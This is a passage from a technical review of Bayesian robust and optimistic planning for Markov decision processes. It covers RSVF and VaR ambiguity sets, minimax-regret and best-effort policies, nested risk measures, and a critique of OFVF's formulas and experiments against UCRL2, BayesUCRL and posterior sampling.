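Lobo and colleagues instead group RSVF with the weighted sets and write that these methods "still construct Bayesian credible sets", which can be unnecessarily large. This is accurate for the weighted sets, which must contain the true model with high probability, but not for RSVF's usual construction. In the example with two candidate value functions, the posterior probability that the RSVF ball contains the true model is under 1%. RSVF builds credible regions only when its loop fails to stop within 100 rounds.

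### The number of states

Lobo and colleagues adapt Gupta's result for large amounts of data, in which the smallest safe set is essentially an ellipsoid and credible regions are larger. They call the ellipsoid the VaR ambiguity set. In units of posterior standard deviations, its radius is the normal quantile at 1 − α. Any credible region must extend further than this in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

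√(χ² quantile at 1 − α with S − 1 degrees of freedom) / (normal quantile at 1 − α)

(The theorem states the ratio correctly, but one sentence in the paper inverts it.) The radius of the VaR set is independent of the number of states, as the paper describes it, only when α is fixed. The guarantee requires α = δ/S, so both sets grow with the number of states S. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.05.

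| Next states | Radius of the VaR set | Factor for credible regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

The VaR radius grows by only half when the number of states grows a hundredfold, so the advantage over credible regions still increases with the size of the problem.

With limited data, the half-spaces may have no safe intersection, as the three-model example showed. The VaR operator doesn't need one. At its fixed point, it is equivalent to a robust MDP with a single half-space for each state and action, the one that fits the final value function. This half-space is large and contains the true model with probability 1 − α, but it still gives a tight bound because its boundary is in the right place for that value function.

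### How much return the method can lose

The equivalent robust MDP is rectangular, so the adversary can still make every state turn out badly at once. In the simplified river from the previous section, the percentile criterion allowed a guarantee of 18, while dividing the 5% allowance among 12 state-action pairs gave only 10. The VaR method divides it among only six states, which raises the guarantee to about 11.

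Lobo and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. Let ρ* be the best possible value of the percentile criterion and ρ̂ the guarantee that their method gives. Then

ρ* − ρ̂ ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · max over s, a of [ high quantile − low quantile ]

Both are quantiles of the one-step value p·(r + γv̂), where v̂ is now the VaR fixed point. The low quantile is at level δ/S and the high one at level 1 − (1 − δ)/S. With a single state, both levels equal δ, so the difference between the quantiles is zero and the method is exact.

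With many states the limit is loose. For 100 states, δ = 0.05 and normal posteriors, the two quantiles are about 5.6 standard deviations apart. If γ is 0.9, the method could lose up to 56 standard deviations of the most uncertain one-step value. But the limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

### Results in three domains

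The tests covered RiverSwim with five states, inventory management with 30 states and 30 actions, and the pest population problem with 50 states and five actions. The population problem had two versions, one with 80 posterior models for planning and one with 800. Lobo and colleagues scored each policy by the δ-quantile of its return over a separate set of posterior models. This measures how well the policy does on the percentile criterion, not how tight the method's own guarantee is.

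The table gives average scores for δ = 0.05. Higher is better, and the population scores are negative because they represent costs. The credible regions are L1 balls. According to the authors, the "soft-robust" method maximizes the average return over the posterior and offers no guarantee against bad models.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, 80 models | Population, 800 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
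| VaR | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Weighted credible region | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The VaR policy clearly beat the unweighted credible region on inventory and on both population problems. On RiverSwim, the differences among the first three methods were smaller than the margin of error, about 5 for VaR. Weighting closed nearly all the gap on inventory but little of it in the smaller population test.

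VaR's advantage shrank at milder levels. At δ = 0.15, the soft-robust method scored 115 on RiverSwim, compared with 84 for VaR, though VaR still led on the population problems. At δ = 0.3, the soft-robust method scored highest on all four tests. This is expected, because the 30% quantile is much closer to the average than the 5% quantile is, while the VaR method is still conservative at every step.

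With only 80 posterior models, the tests are a limited check on the theory. For 50 states, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires the 0.1% quantile at each state. There is a 92% chance that all 80 models lie above that quantile, so even the lowest of them would usually be too optimistic.

One way to use fewer draws is to assume the posterior is normal and compute each quantile from the mean and standard deviation. Lobo and colleagues tested this normal version too. At δ = 0.05 it scored 452.8 on inventory and −4,570 on the larger population problem, close to the sampled version's scores, but it did worse on the smaller population problem (−4,006). It can also be unsafe when the posterior is skewed. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, the normal formula gives a 0.1% quantile of about 0.02, but the exact value is about −0.12.

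The comparison again leaves out RSVF, and the method the paper takes from Russel and Petrik's work is the unweighted credible region. The claim that VaR planning gives at least as high a guarantee as RSVF therefore rests on the derivation above, and nobody has measured how large the difference is in practice.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The VaR method's proof uses the union bound to combine the states. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses the same kind of quantile update but replaces the union bound with the exact calculation for posteriors that are independent across states. As with RSVF, the improvement is small. At δ = 0.05, the allowance for each state grows by less than 3%, regardless of the number of states.

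*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalizes the operator by nesting two risk measures. The inner measure covers the randomness of the next state under a given model, and the outer covers uncertainty about the model. The paper proves that the resulting operator is a contraction. The VaR operator has the same nested form, with an ordinary average inside and a quantile outside.

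Another limitation Lobo and colleagues named is that their method ignores correlations between the errors in different states and actions. They suggested replacing value at risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst α share of models. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates such a CVaR operator from posterior draws and plans with it while the learner is still collecting data.

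CVaR is more cautious than value at risk at the same level (about 0.23 versus 0.29 in the running example), but it avoids the dependency loop in another way. CVaR equals the lowest expected value over all reweightings of the posterior that raise no model's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. The average models under these reweightings form a single convex set that doesn't depend on v. A planner who accepts the lower bound can therefore build the ambiguity set once, before knowing the value function.

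## Other answers to over-cautious planning, 2021 to 2026

RSVF narrows the set of models, but the planner still optimizes for the worst model in it. Other researchers have changed the objective. Any alternative has to match or outweigh the main practical advantage of worst-case planning, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the return before anyone uses the policy.

### Minimax regret

Suppose the data leave two possible models, a hard one and an easy one, and the planner has two policies to choose from.

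| Policy | Return in the hard model | Return in the easy model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 60 | 2 |

A worst-case planner picks A, because 10 is more than 8. Compared with B, this gains 2 if the hard model is true and loses 40 if the easy one is. Regret here means a policy's shortfall from the best policy for the same model, not the reward lost while learning. A minimax-regret planner picks B, the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

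min over π of max over P of [ ρ*(P) − ρ(π, P) ]

where ρ*(P) is the best return that any policy can earn under P. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow used a similar comparison in 2016, but with the existing policy in place of each model's own optimum. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the main argument for regret. A low return can come from a bad policy or from a model that is hard for every policy, and the worst case doesn't distinguish between them.

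But a planner that minimizes regret gives up the guaranteed minimum return. Suppose the current policy earns 9 under both models. A's guaranteed return of 10 justifies replacing it, but B's maximum regret of 2 does not, because a policy with small regret can have any return. B would earn only 8 in the hard model. The planner can still compute a safe return estimate for B from posterior draws, but minimizing regret does nothing to make that estimate high.

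The choice can also depend on a policy that nobody would use. For example, a policy C that earns 60 in the hard model and −100 in the easy one has a largest regret of 160, so the planner rejects it. But adding C raises the hard model's optimum to 60, which makes the largest regret 50 for A and 52 for B, so the planner now chooses A.

An RSVF user who switched to this aim would also have to give up RSVF's small sets, because regret compares policies across plausible models and these sets may contain hardly any of them. The user could instead use complete models drawn from the posterior.

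### Computing regret step by step

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, showed that regret has its own Bellman equation. They worked with costs and a goal state, but the idea carries over to discounted rewards. If v* is the optimal value function for a model, the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards is

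gap(s, a) = v*(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ p(s, a)·v* ]

A policy's regret is the expected discounted sum of these gaps. In the algorithm, an adversary picks the model that maximizes the current gap plus the future regret, and the planner picks the action that minimizes this total.

If the adversary can change models at every step, it can combine parts of models that never occur together. In one test, an underwater glider would set out at an unknown time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the possible models were 12 hourly forecasts of the ocean currents. A step-by-step adversary could use the morning current in one place and the afternoon current in the next. Rigter and colleagues therefore made the adversary keep the same model for n steps. Larger values of n gave better policies, but each update then requires solving an integer program whose solution time can grow exponentially.

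The 2020 paper claimed that the one-step version is exact for rectangular sets. Rigter (2022) withdrew the claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, because the gap uses optimal future values from the model chosen for the current step, while the adversary may choose a different model later. An efficient exact method is unlikely, because finding a policy's largest regret is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. This result dates from the 2016 paper, but Engelen and colleagues point out that its proof relied on restricting the policies, and they give a proof without that restriction.

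### Preparing several policies

A single policy has to compromise between models. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the planner learns the true model just before using a policy. For example, a rescue team may train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learn the real one on arrival. Each policy requires training and approval, so the team can prepare only k of them. The planner therefore looks for the set of k policies with the smallest regret when the team uses the best one for the real layout.

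The problem is NP-hard even for one policy. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of models, one for each clause. The policy's action in each state sets one variable to true or false, and each model gives a reward of 1 if its clause is true. A policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to divide the models into k groups and over policies for each group. It avoids checking every policy by solving each model separately under the actions still allowed. A shared policy can't do better than these separate solutions, so the largest shortfall among them is a lower bound on its regret. The search can skip any branch whose bound is too high.

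Across six kinds of problem, adding the second policy reduced regret the most. In a power-management problem with six models, regret fell from 5.92 with one policy to zero with two. On a maintenance problem with k = 2 and up to 501 states or 100 models, KAPS found provably optimal solutions within about 100 seconds.

With one policy, KAPS had the lowest regret on 11 of 13 problems and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. On the smaller disaster-rescue problem its regret was 0.34, compared with 0.57 for Rigter and colleagues' method. The comparison used versions of the methods whose policies depend only on the current state, although Rigter and colleagues had found that a limited memory of the time step was crucial. A much simpler method also did well, matching KAPS on five of the 13 problems and taking about a second at most. It solves each model separately, scores every resulting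 policy on all the models and keeps the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Engelen and colleagues drop the assumption that someone reveals the model. Their planner also prepares a small set of policies, but a selection rule chooses among them during use as evidence accumulates. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With the single calibration 1/2, the largest regret is 1/4. With 0, 1/2 and 1 it is 1/16, and with five evenly spaced calibrations it is 1/64. These figures assume the rule always selects the best calibration available, so they exclude the additional regret from finding it.

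Having several policies helps an RSVF user only if new information will arrive. An inspection that identifies the model also makes the expected return definite again, but only after the owners have approved the policies.

### Choosing among policies that tie in the worst case

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) keeps the worst-case aim and improves the choice among policies that achieve it. Its example has two states, and only the second gives a reward, 1 per step. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action reaches the second state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero and the worst-case criterion does not distinguish between them. But if ξ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, always taking the action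 with probability ξ earns 4.5, while always taking the other earns 6.2.

One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in the set and higher under at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, provided that the adversary chooses separately for each state. Their algorithm finds one in up to three stages:

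1. Solve the robust MDP and keep every action that ties for the best worst case.
2. Solve it again for the best case, using only those actions.
3. If ties remain, compare how fast the value changes as the model moves between the worst and best cases. Prefer the fastest rise at the worst case and then, among actions still tied, the slowest rise at the best case.

The tests used a slippery grid in which each move came in two versions, one with a fixed probability p of slipping and the other with an unknown probability of at most p. The two versions tie in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to pick whichever version came first in the input. When the fixed version always came first, PRISM chose the best-effort version in only 21% to 23% of states. A second pass for the best case raised this to 100%, but increased the running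 time from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds with 100 states and from 49 to 54 seconds with 10,000. In a separate implementation with 900 states, the best-case pass increased the time from about 163 to 274 seconds, while using the rates of change instead took 172 seconds.

Breaking ties doesn't reduce RSVF's lower bound on return. RSVF checks the ball for every action, so the bound holds for any policy built from tied actions. But tie-breaking helps only when the ties are exact. In the table above, A's worst case is strictly better than B's, so a best-effort planner still chooses A and may forgo 40. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are almost tied.

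Dominance is also rarer with the sets RSVF uses. In the two-state example, the same ξ governs both actions. RSVF's adversary chooses a model separately for each action, so it can give one tied action its worst model and the other a better one. One tied action can therefore dominate the other only if the other's value is constant over its set, as with the fixed slipping probability. The best case over an RSVF ball isn't a good tie-breaker, because the ball needn't contain plausible models. A more natural rule would be to pick the tied policy with the highest average return over the posterior. Abate and colleagues leave the use of a prior to future work.

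### Separate measures for chance and model uncertainty

RSVF guarantees an expected return, so it does not protect against an unlucky run. Suppose a treatment is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the posterior gives equal weight to failure rates of 5% and 20%. The expected returns are 95 and 80, so a cautious planner can guarantee an expected return of 80, but a patient whose treatment fails still gets 0.

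The nested risk measures in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* take account of both bad luck and model errors. For rewards, the Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of Outer[ Inner( r + γv ) ]

where the inner measure is for chance and the outer one for model uncertainty. For the treatment, let the inner measure be the average over the worst 20% of outcomes. It gives 75 under the lower failure rate and 0 under the higher one. If the outer measure is the average over the worst half of the models, the final score is 0. Pooling the two sources of uncertainty first would give an overall failure rate of 12.5% and a score of 37.5, which hides the fact that one of the models is much worse.

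The inner measure can change behaviour even when the model is known. In a test game, the player sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and can bet on whether the next ten will give more or fewer. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A player who maximizes the average outcome abstains only after six heads, while one who maximizes the average of the worst 20% of outcomes abstains after any number from two to seven.

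The paper's guarantee bounds the difference between the computed value and the value that the same inner measure gives under the true model. The bound is proportional to the outer risk of the L1 distance between the posterior's models and the true one, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Because the planner can't calculate the bound without knowing the true model, and the computed value may be too high or too low, that value is not a safe estimate of the return.

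A second theorem gives a number of observations that is enough for a near-optimal policy, but the number can be very large. With 10 states, three actions, costs of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and both measures averaging over the worst half, the formula gives at least 6 billion transitions for getting within 1 of the best possible risk value, on a scale that runs to 10. In the coin game, which has 11 states, the method converged to the best policy within 2,000 steps.

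The same equation makes v a lower bound on the expected return with probability at least 1 − δ if the outer risk measure averages over the worst δ/S share of models, where S is the number of states. This average is never above the corresponding value at risk, and an inner average over bad outcomes is never above the expected value, so the lemma behind RSVF's guarantee applies. The paper's tests used the worst 60% of models, which is far milder. For a normal posterior, the average over that share is only 0.64 standard deviations below the mean, so even for a single step it would exceed the true value about 26% of the time.

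Nesting also compounds caution from step to step, as rectangular sets do. Rigter illustrates this with two steps, each equally likely to go well or badly. The worst half of the four possible outcomes has costs of 2 and 4, which average 3. Taking the worst half at each step assumes that both steps go badly, which gives a cost of 4. Adding an inner measure to RSVF protects against bad runs, but usually makes the policy more cautious and lowers the promised return.

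The outer measure helped when the researchers changed the environment after training. In the coin game, averaging over the worst 60% of models gave lower worst-case costs than averaging over all of them. But the cautious outer measure did worse than a plain average in a test on real prices, where the task was to limit the losses from selling a one-year stock-index option. Losses on the two indices tested were 401 and 190 with the outer measure, 96 and 99 with a plain average, and 455 and 253 with a standard hedging formula. Each figure comes from a single year of prices, so luck may explain much of the difference.

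## OFVF in 2019: using the construction to explore

RSVF plans from a fixed log of data. In *Robust Exploration with Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets*, Russel, Gu and Petrik (2019) adapted RSVF's construction for an agent that collects its own data. They called the new method optimism in the face of sensible value functions (OFVF).

The agent works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. Before each episode, it uses the data so far to choose a policy. It follows that policy to the end of the episode and then adds the new transitions to the data. Its regret is how much less reward it collects while learning than the best policy would have collected.

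The running example shows why the agent can't just plan with its best estimate. With next-state values (0, 0, 1), the true value of acting in s₁ is 0.5, but the posterior mean is 0.46. Suppose the agent also has a second action with a known value of 0.48. If it plans with the posterior mean, it takes the second action in every episode, never collects more data about the first, and loses 0.02 each time. Russel and colleagues compared OFVF with two established methods for avoiding this problem.

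### Optimism: UCRL2 and BayesUCRL

An optimistic agent values each action at the highest level that the data make plausible. In the example the uncertain action might well be worth 0.6, so the agent tries it and learns more about it. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built the algorithm UCRL2 on this principle. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and average rewards from the data.
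2. Build a plausibility set, which contains every model close enough to these estimates. For the transitions, this means an L1 ball for each state and action.
3. Find the policy and the model in the set that together give the highest average reward.
4. Follow that policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, then start again.

Step 3 does the opposite of what the adversary does in robust planning. In a ball of radius d, the planner shifts d/2 of probability from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one, as if the agent could choose the transition probabilities as well as the action.

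Optimism works because of a simple way of splitting the regret. Let V* be the best possible return, V the true return of the chosen policy, and V̂ the optimistic estimate for that policy. Then

V* − V = (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − V)

If the set contains the true model, V̂ is at least V*, so the first bracket is never positive. The regret is then at most the second bracket, the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its policy. This overestimate shrinks as the agent follows the policy and collects data. So either the policy is nearly optimal or the agent learns something useful from following it.

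Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) )

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. D is the diameter of the MDP, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. They also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT).

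The constants in the upper bound are large. In RiverSwim, the diameter is about 22.5, the average number of steps it takes to swim from the left end to the right. With six states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the bound only falls below T, the most an agent could lose, after about a billion steps.

The plausibility sets are large too. UCRL2 uses a radius of √(14S · log(2At/δ)/n), where t is the current time step. In the running example, with δ = 0.1, this is more than 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two probability vectors. The set therefore contains every probability vector, and the optimistic value of the uncertain action is 1. The smaller Hoeffding set gives 0.97. If the third state kept appearing in half the transitions, the value under UCRL2's set would stay at 1 until the agent had seen about 375 transitions.

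BayesUCRL replaces these balls with Bayesian credible regions. In the example, the 90% region gives an optimistic value of about 0.71. Russel and colleagues base the size of the region on the 1/t quantile of the posterior samples, so the allowance for error shrinks over time, but they don't give the other details.

### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the agent draws one complete model from the posterior before each episode, finds the best policy for that model, and follows it until the episode ends. PSRL therefore needs no plausibility set. The idea of acting on a random draw goes back to 1933, and Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gave bounds on PSRL's regret.

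In the example, the agent draws a third probability from Beta(6, 7) and takes the uncertain action if the draw is above 0.48. This happens in about 44% of episodes, which is also the posterior probability that the uncertain action is better. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls this family of methods "probability matching" and classes it separately from optimism. The agent rarely tries an action that is unlikely to be best, but it still sometimes tries one it knows little about.

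Keeping the same model for a whole episode matters when exploration takes several steps. An agent that drew a new model at every step might set out for a distant state and turn back halfway. PSRL also needs little computation, because it solves one ordinary MDP per episode.

### The case for robust exploration

Russel and colleagues thought that both approaches took too little account of danger. An agent that is too optimistic about a potentially catastrophic situation can walk into it, and they gave the examples of a self-driving car hitting a wall and a robot falling off a cliff. What the agent learns from such an event may not justify the harm, so they proposed "robust exploration", in which the agent avoids these situations and keeps its worst-case exploration cost low. They wrote that optimistic algorithms and PSRL "cannot guarantee robustness while exploring".

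Although this argument might suggest planning for the worst case, OFVF builds sets the way RSVF does and then plans for the best model in them. Russel and colleagues introduce it as "an optimistic counter part of RSVF". It belongs to the same family as UCRL2 and BayesUCRL but differs in how high its optimistic estimates go. Russel's survey, published three months earlier, treated exploration and robust planning as separate problems, with optimism suited to exploration and worst-case planning to robustness. OFVF addresses exploration, although the paper describes it in the language of robust planning.

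### The algorithm

OFVF runs the same loop as RSVF, but solves the MDP for the best case over the balls instead of the worst. If the balls are not optimistic enough for the resulting value function, OFVF adds that function to the candidates and fits the balls again.

The published algorithm covers only this planning step. The agent would run it before each episode, with a posterior that includes the latest data. Like RSVF's loop, it might never stop, and the OFVF paper doesn't mention a limit on the number of rounds or a switch to credible regions.

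### Two formulas that need reversing

Russel and colleagues took the formulas from the 2018 RSVF paper and changed only one word. RSVF requires the minimum of (p − p*)·v over the ambiguity set to be at most 0, with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). The OFVF version, condition (5) in the paper, replaces the minimum with the maximum and leaves the rest alone:

Pr[ max over p of (p − p*)·v ≤ 0 given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ/(SA)

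As printed, even the best model in the set must be worth no more than the true one. This is more pessimistic than RSVF. An optimistic estimate needs the opposite inequality:

Pr[ max over p of (p − p*)·v ≥ 0 given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ/(SA)

The second error is in the target value g. Equation (6) defines it as in RSVF, as a lower quantile that the truth probably exceeds, but OFVF needs the value that the truth probably does not exceed:

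g = the smallest k for which Pr[ p*·v ≤ k given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ/(SA)

The linear program that fits the ball, equation (7), needs no change once it receives the right g.

In the running example, the printed formula gives the uncertain action a value of 0.29, and the corrected one gives 0.64. The known action has a value of 0.48, so the agent explores only under the corrected formula. Under the printed one, it never tries the uncertain action, which is the failure that optimism is supposed to prevent.

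The next table adds the second value function, (2, 1, 0), from the earlier example. The corrected ball is centred at about (0.47, 0, 0.53) and has a radius of 0.21. The ball for the printed formulas is the RSVF ball from the earlier section.

| Set | Best case for (0, 0, 1) | Best case for (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Credible region | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| OFVF ball, corrected formulas | 0.64 | 1.15 |
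| OFVF ball, printed formulas | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The corrected ball gives the lowest estimates that are still optimistic at the 90% level. Like the RSVF ball, it contains neither the true model nor the posterior mean. With the formulas as printed, both estimates fall below the truth.

The printed formulas also conflict. The ball touches the hyperplane p·v = g for each candidate, so its best case is at least g, but the printed condition requires a best case of at most g. Both can hold only when the best case equals g, as it does for a ball of radius zero. In the table, the best cases (0.45 and 0.79) exceed the lower quantiles (0.29 and 0.55), so the condition fails even for functions already on the list, and adding more candidates wouldn't help.

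The errors are probably only in the text. Russel and colleagues describe their sets as "sufficiently optimistic", and a method that used lower quantiles would have had trouble exploring. But the paper is the only full description of OFVF, and Russel's 2021 dissertation doesn't correct the formulas. The dissertation assumes throughout that exploration is impossible, has no chapter on OFVF, and mentions the study in only one sentence, as a test of RSVF "in online setting for safe exploration purpose".

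### How much caution does tighter optimism add?

An example with a real danger in it shows how OFVF would behave. A delivery robot can take a safe route, which earns 5, or a shortcut, which earns 10 if all goes well and −100 if the robot falls. It has taken the shortcut eight times without falling. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the probability of a fall, q, is Beta(1, 9), and the shortcut's expected return is 10 − 110q. The methods value it very differently:

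| Method, at the 90% level where one applies | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | −15 | Safe route |
| Posterior mean | −1 | Safe route |
| PSRL | A random draw | Shortcut in 34% of episodes |
| OFVF, corrected | 8.7 | Shortcut |
| BayesUCRL | 10 | Shortcut |

OFVF sends the robot down the shortcut more readily than PSRL, which Russel and colleagues had criticized as too optimistic. If the robot fell on the ninth trip, OFVF's estimate would drop to 4.0 and the robot would switch to the safe route.

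OFVF would choose differently from BayesUCRL only if the safe route were worth between 8.7 and 10. Tighter estimates prevent some pointless risks, because the agent gives up sooner on actions that are probably bad. But even with tighter estimates, an optimistic agent judges a dangerous action by its best plausible case.

### What can be proved about the corrected version

According to the paper's abstract, theoretical analysis "shows the robustness of OFVF", but the paper contains no theorem and no bound on worst-case or average regret.

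The argument behind RSVF, with its inequalities reversed, does give part of a guarantee. In the discounted setting of the earlier sections, let v̂ be the optimistic value function when the loop stops, and let T now be the ordinary Bellman update under the true model. If the corrected one-step inequality holds for every state and action, then v̂ ≥ Tv̂. Applying T repeatedly, as in the comparison of RSVF with the VaR method, shows that v̂ is at least as high as the true optimum in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ given the data.

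Unlike RSVF, OFVF needs to divide δ by SA. An optimistic estimate must cover both the action the policy takes and the truly best action, which is unknown.

This result bounds the first bracket in the split of the regret, V* − V̂, from above. The second bracket is harder to bound. In UCRL2's proof, the true model and the optimistic one lie in the same ball, so they are at most twice its radius apart, and the radius shrinks as data arrive. An OFVF ball needn't contain the true model and may have a radius of zero, so its size doesn't limit the overestimate. The corrected condition gives a lower bound on the optimistic estimate, but a regret bound would also need an upper bound.

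The allowed probability of failure would also have to shrink over time. With δ fixed at 5%, the estimate could fail to be optimistic in about five of every 100 episodes. Jaksch and colleagues avoid this by making the probability of failure fall steeply with the time step, so that the total over all steps stays below δ.

### The two tests

Russel and colleagues compared OFVF with BayesUCRL and PSRL on two problems, using an uninformative Dirichlet prior, 100 episodes and 100 runs. They left out the original UCRL because it "performs too poorly". For each method, they plotted average-case and worst-case cumulative regret.

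The formula for the worst-case measure takes a supremum within each episode without specifying its range, though in the plots it is presumably the worst of the 100 runs. The text also describes the measured quantity as the error of the optimistic estimates, as in the RSVF tests, while the captions call it cumulative regret. These differ because an agent with a poor estimate may still choose the best action.

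In the first problem, the agent makes one decision. It picks one of three actions, each of which leads to one of three final states with different probabilities. The agent knows the values of the final states. OFVF had the lowest regret of all the methods, on average and in the worst case.

As with RSVF's single-step test, this is the most favourable setting for the method, because the value function is known and nothing compounds from step to step. OFVF's lead over PSRL, which has no confidence level to adjust, may depend partly on the level chosen for OFVF. The paper doesn't report that level. A lower one makes OFVF less optimistic, and an agent that explores less can do better over only 100 episodes.

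The second problem was RiverSwim, where the agent has to swim against the current many times to find the large reward. OFVF again did better than BayesUCRL on both measures, but PSRL did better than either method. Russel and colleagues concluded that OFVF "can offer competitive performance".

OFVF's lead over BayesUCRL fits the theory, because OFVF's sets give lower optimistic estimates at the same confidence level. But the two methods probably used different confidence levels. OFVF divides δ among the state-action pairs, BayesUCRL uses the 1/t quantile, and the paper's general formula for Bayesian plausibility sets doesn't divide δ at all. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the sets' shape and position from the effect of the confidence level.

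Neither problem contains a catastrophe. RiverSwim has no large losses, only small and large rewards, so the worst run is the one in which the agent takes longest to find the large reward. More exploration, or better-directed exploration, would improve such a run. Low worst-case regret in RiverSwim suggests that an agent learns reliably, but it doesn't show whether the agent would avoid a catastrophe.

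### Optimistic everywhere at once

To explain why PSRL performed best, Russel and colleagues used an argument from Osband and Van Roy's *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016). An algorithm that builds a separate set for each state and action is optimistic about all of them at once, so the combined model can be far too optimistic even if each set is tight.

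The simplest example has one starting state, from which the process moves at random to one of many next states. Half of these give a reward of 1 and half give 0. Suppose there are 100 next states and the agent has seen 1,000 episodes, so it has visited each state about ten times. If the agent treats the rewards as noisy with a standard deviation of 1, each state's estimated reward has a standard error of 0.32. These errors partly cancel when averaged over all the states, so the average has a standard error of only 0.03. But an optimistic agent that raises every estimate by one standard error raises the average by 0.32. That is ten times the average's standard error, and the ratio is the square root of the number of states.

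This happens even when the agent knows the transition probabilities perfectly and only the rewards are uncertain. Osband and Van Roy confirmed it in simulations with 1,000 episodes of data. As the number of states grew, UCRL2's estimates became less accurate, while PSRL's remained stable.

The same thing happens over time. The simplified river from the section on the RSVF experiments has five stretches to cross, a prize worth 100 at the end, and 100 recorded attempts at each stretch. Pessimism about every stretch had lowered the value at the start from 21 to 10. Optimism raises it in the same way:

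| Success probability used | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean on every stretch | 21 |
| Whole river at once: 95% quantile of the return | 24 |
| 95% quantile on every stretch | 28 |
| 99.58% quantile on every stretch | 32 |

An estimate of 24 would be enough to be optimistic at the 95% level. The last row divides the 5% allowance among RiverSwim's 12 state-action pairs, as OFVF does, and every one-step bound in it is exact. OFVF therefore could not give an estimate below 32 here, however well it fitted its sets. PSRL draws a success probability for each stretch separately, so a lucky draw for one tends to offset an unlucky draw for another. In about 90% of its sampled models, the value is between 18 and 24.

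Suppose that staying at the near end of the river is worth 26. The posterior probability that the prize is worth more is under 1%, so PSRL would go for the prize in under 1% of episodes. OFVF would keep swimming toward it until its estimate of the prize's value fell from 32 to below 26. OFVF can tighten each set, but it can't remove the excess optimism that comes from combining them.

Osband and Van Roy also proved that if any optimistic algorithm has a regret bound whose proof uses the split described above, then PSRL's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most about twice that bound. Given the data, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution, so their best returns are equal on average, and the first bracket averages zero without any plausibility set. Like RSVF's guarantee, this result depends on the prior.

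The largest test used a chain of up to 100 states in which the agent earns a positive expected reward only by going right at every step. With simple random exploration, the number of episodes needed would grow as 2 to the power of the chain's length. PSRL found the best policy for every length in all ten runs, although the chains were chosen to be hard and did not come from its prior. Doubling the length multiplied the learning time by roughly 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2.

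An optimistic algorithm might avoid the problem by using ellipsoidal sets, the natural shape for combined errors, which leave out the corners where everything goes well at once. Osband and Van Roy expected that someone would find an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL, but argued that planning with such sets would probably be intractable. Even in a simpler setting with one decision at a time, finding the best point in an ellipsoidal set can be NP-hard. Robust planning faces the same choice between a tractable rectangular set and a more realistic one.

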